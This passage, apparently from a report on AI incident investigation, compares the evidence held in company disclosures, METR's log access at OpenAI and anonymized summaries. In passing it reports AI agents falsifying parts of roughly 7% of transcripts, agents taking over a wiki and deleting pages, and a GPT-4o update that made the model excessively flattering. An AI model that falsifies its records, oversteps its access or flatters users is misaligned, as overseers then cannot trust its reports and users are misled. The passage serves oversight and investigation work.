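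Outsiders could not have discovered this from the July post alone. The transcript would not have been enough either, because the experiments also required access to the model. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can at least check Anthropic's interpretation of what the model wrote.

Some incidents originate in training in ways that even the developer has trouble identifying. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Conversation logs would have shown the flattery but not these changes.

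The table compares what an investigator needs with what three kinds of source provide. It uses Anthropic's July post as the example of a company disclosure, though many such disclosures are less detailed.

| Evidence needed | Anthropic's post of 30 July | METR's access at OpenAI | Anonymized yearly summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the agent's reasoning | Summaries and a few short quotations | About 1,300 transcripts, with 30 raw excerpts in the published report | None |
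| System documentation and access to the model | Model names and the safeguards in use | Interviews with staff, but no use of the main model | None |
| Tools and test environment | An outline of what went wrong | Detailed information about the tests and shared tools | Perhaps a phrase about the type of fault |
| Sequence of events | The order of the main actions | A reconstructed timeline | Perhaps the number of incidents in the year |

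Even METR's logs gave only approximate start and end times for each agent and no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct these and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The investigators also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A regulator that receives only a written summary of such logs could not notice either problem.

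The researchers who exposed the wiki incident rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this because the agents had written on a public site that kept old versions of its pages. Outsiders have no such record when an agent enters a private company's servers.

Researchers could use sensitive logs without an authority having to publish them. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. Investigators would need the right to publish their conclusions, and developers shouldn't be able to redact the cause of an incident.
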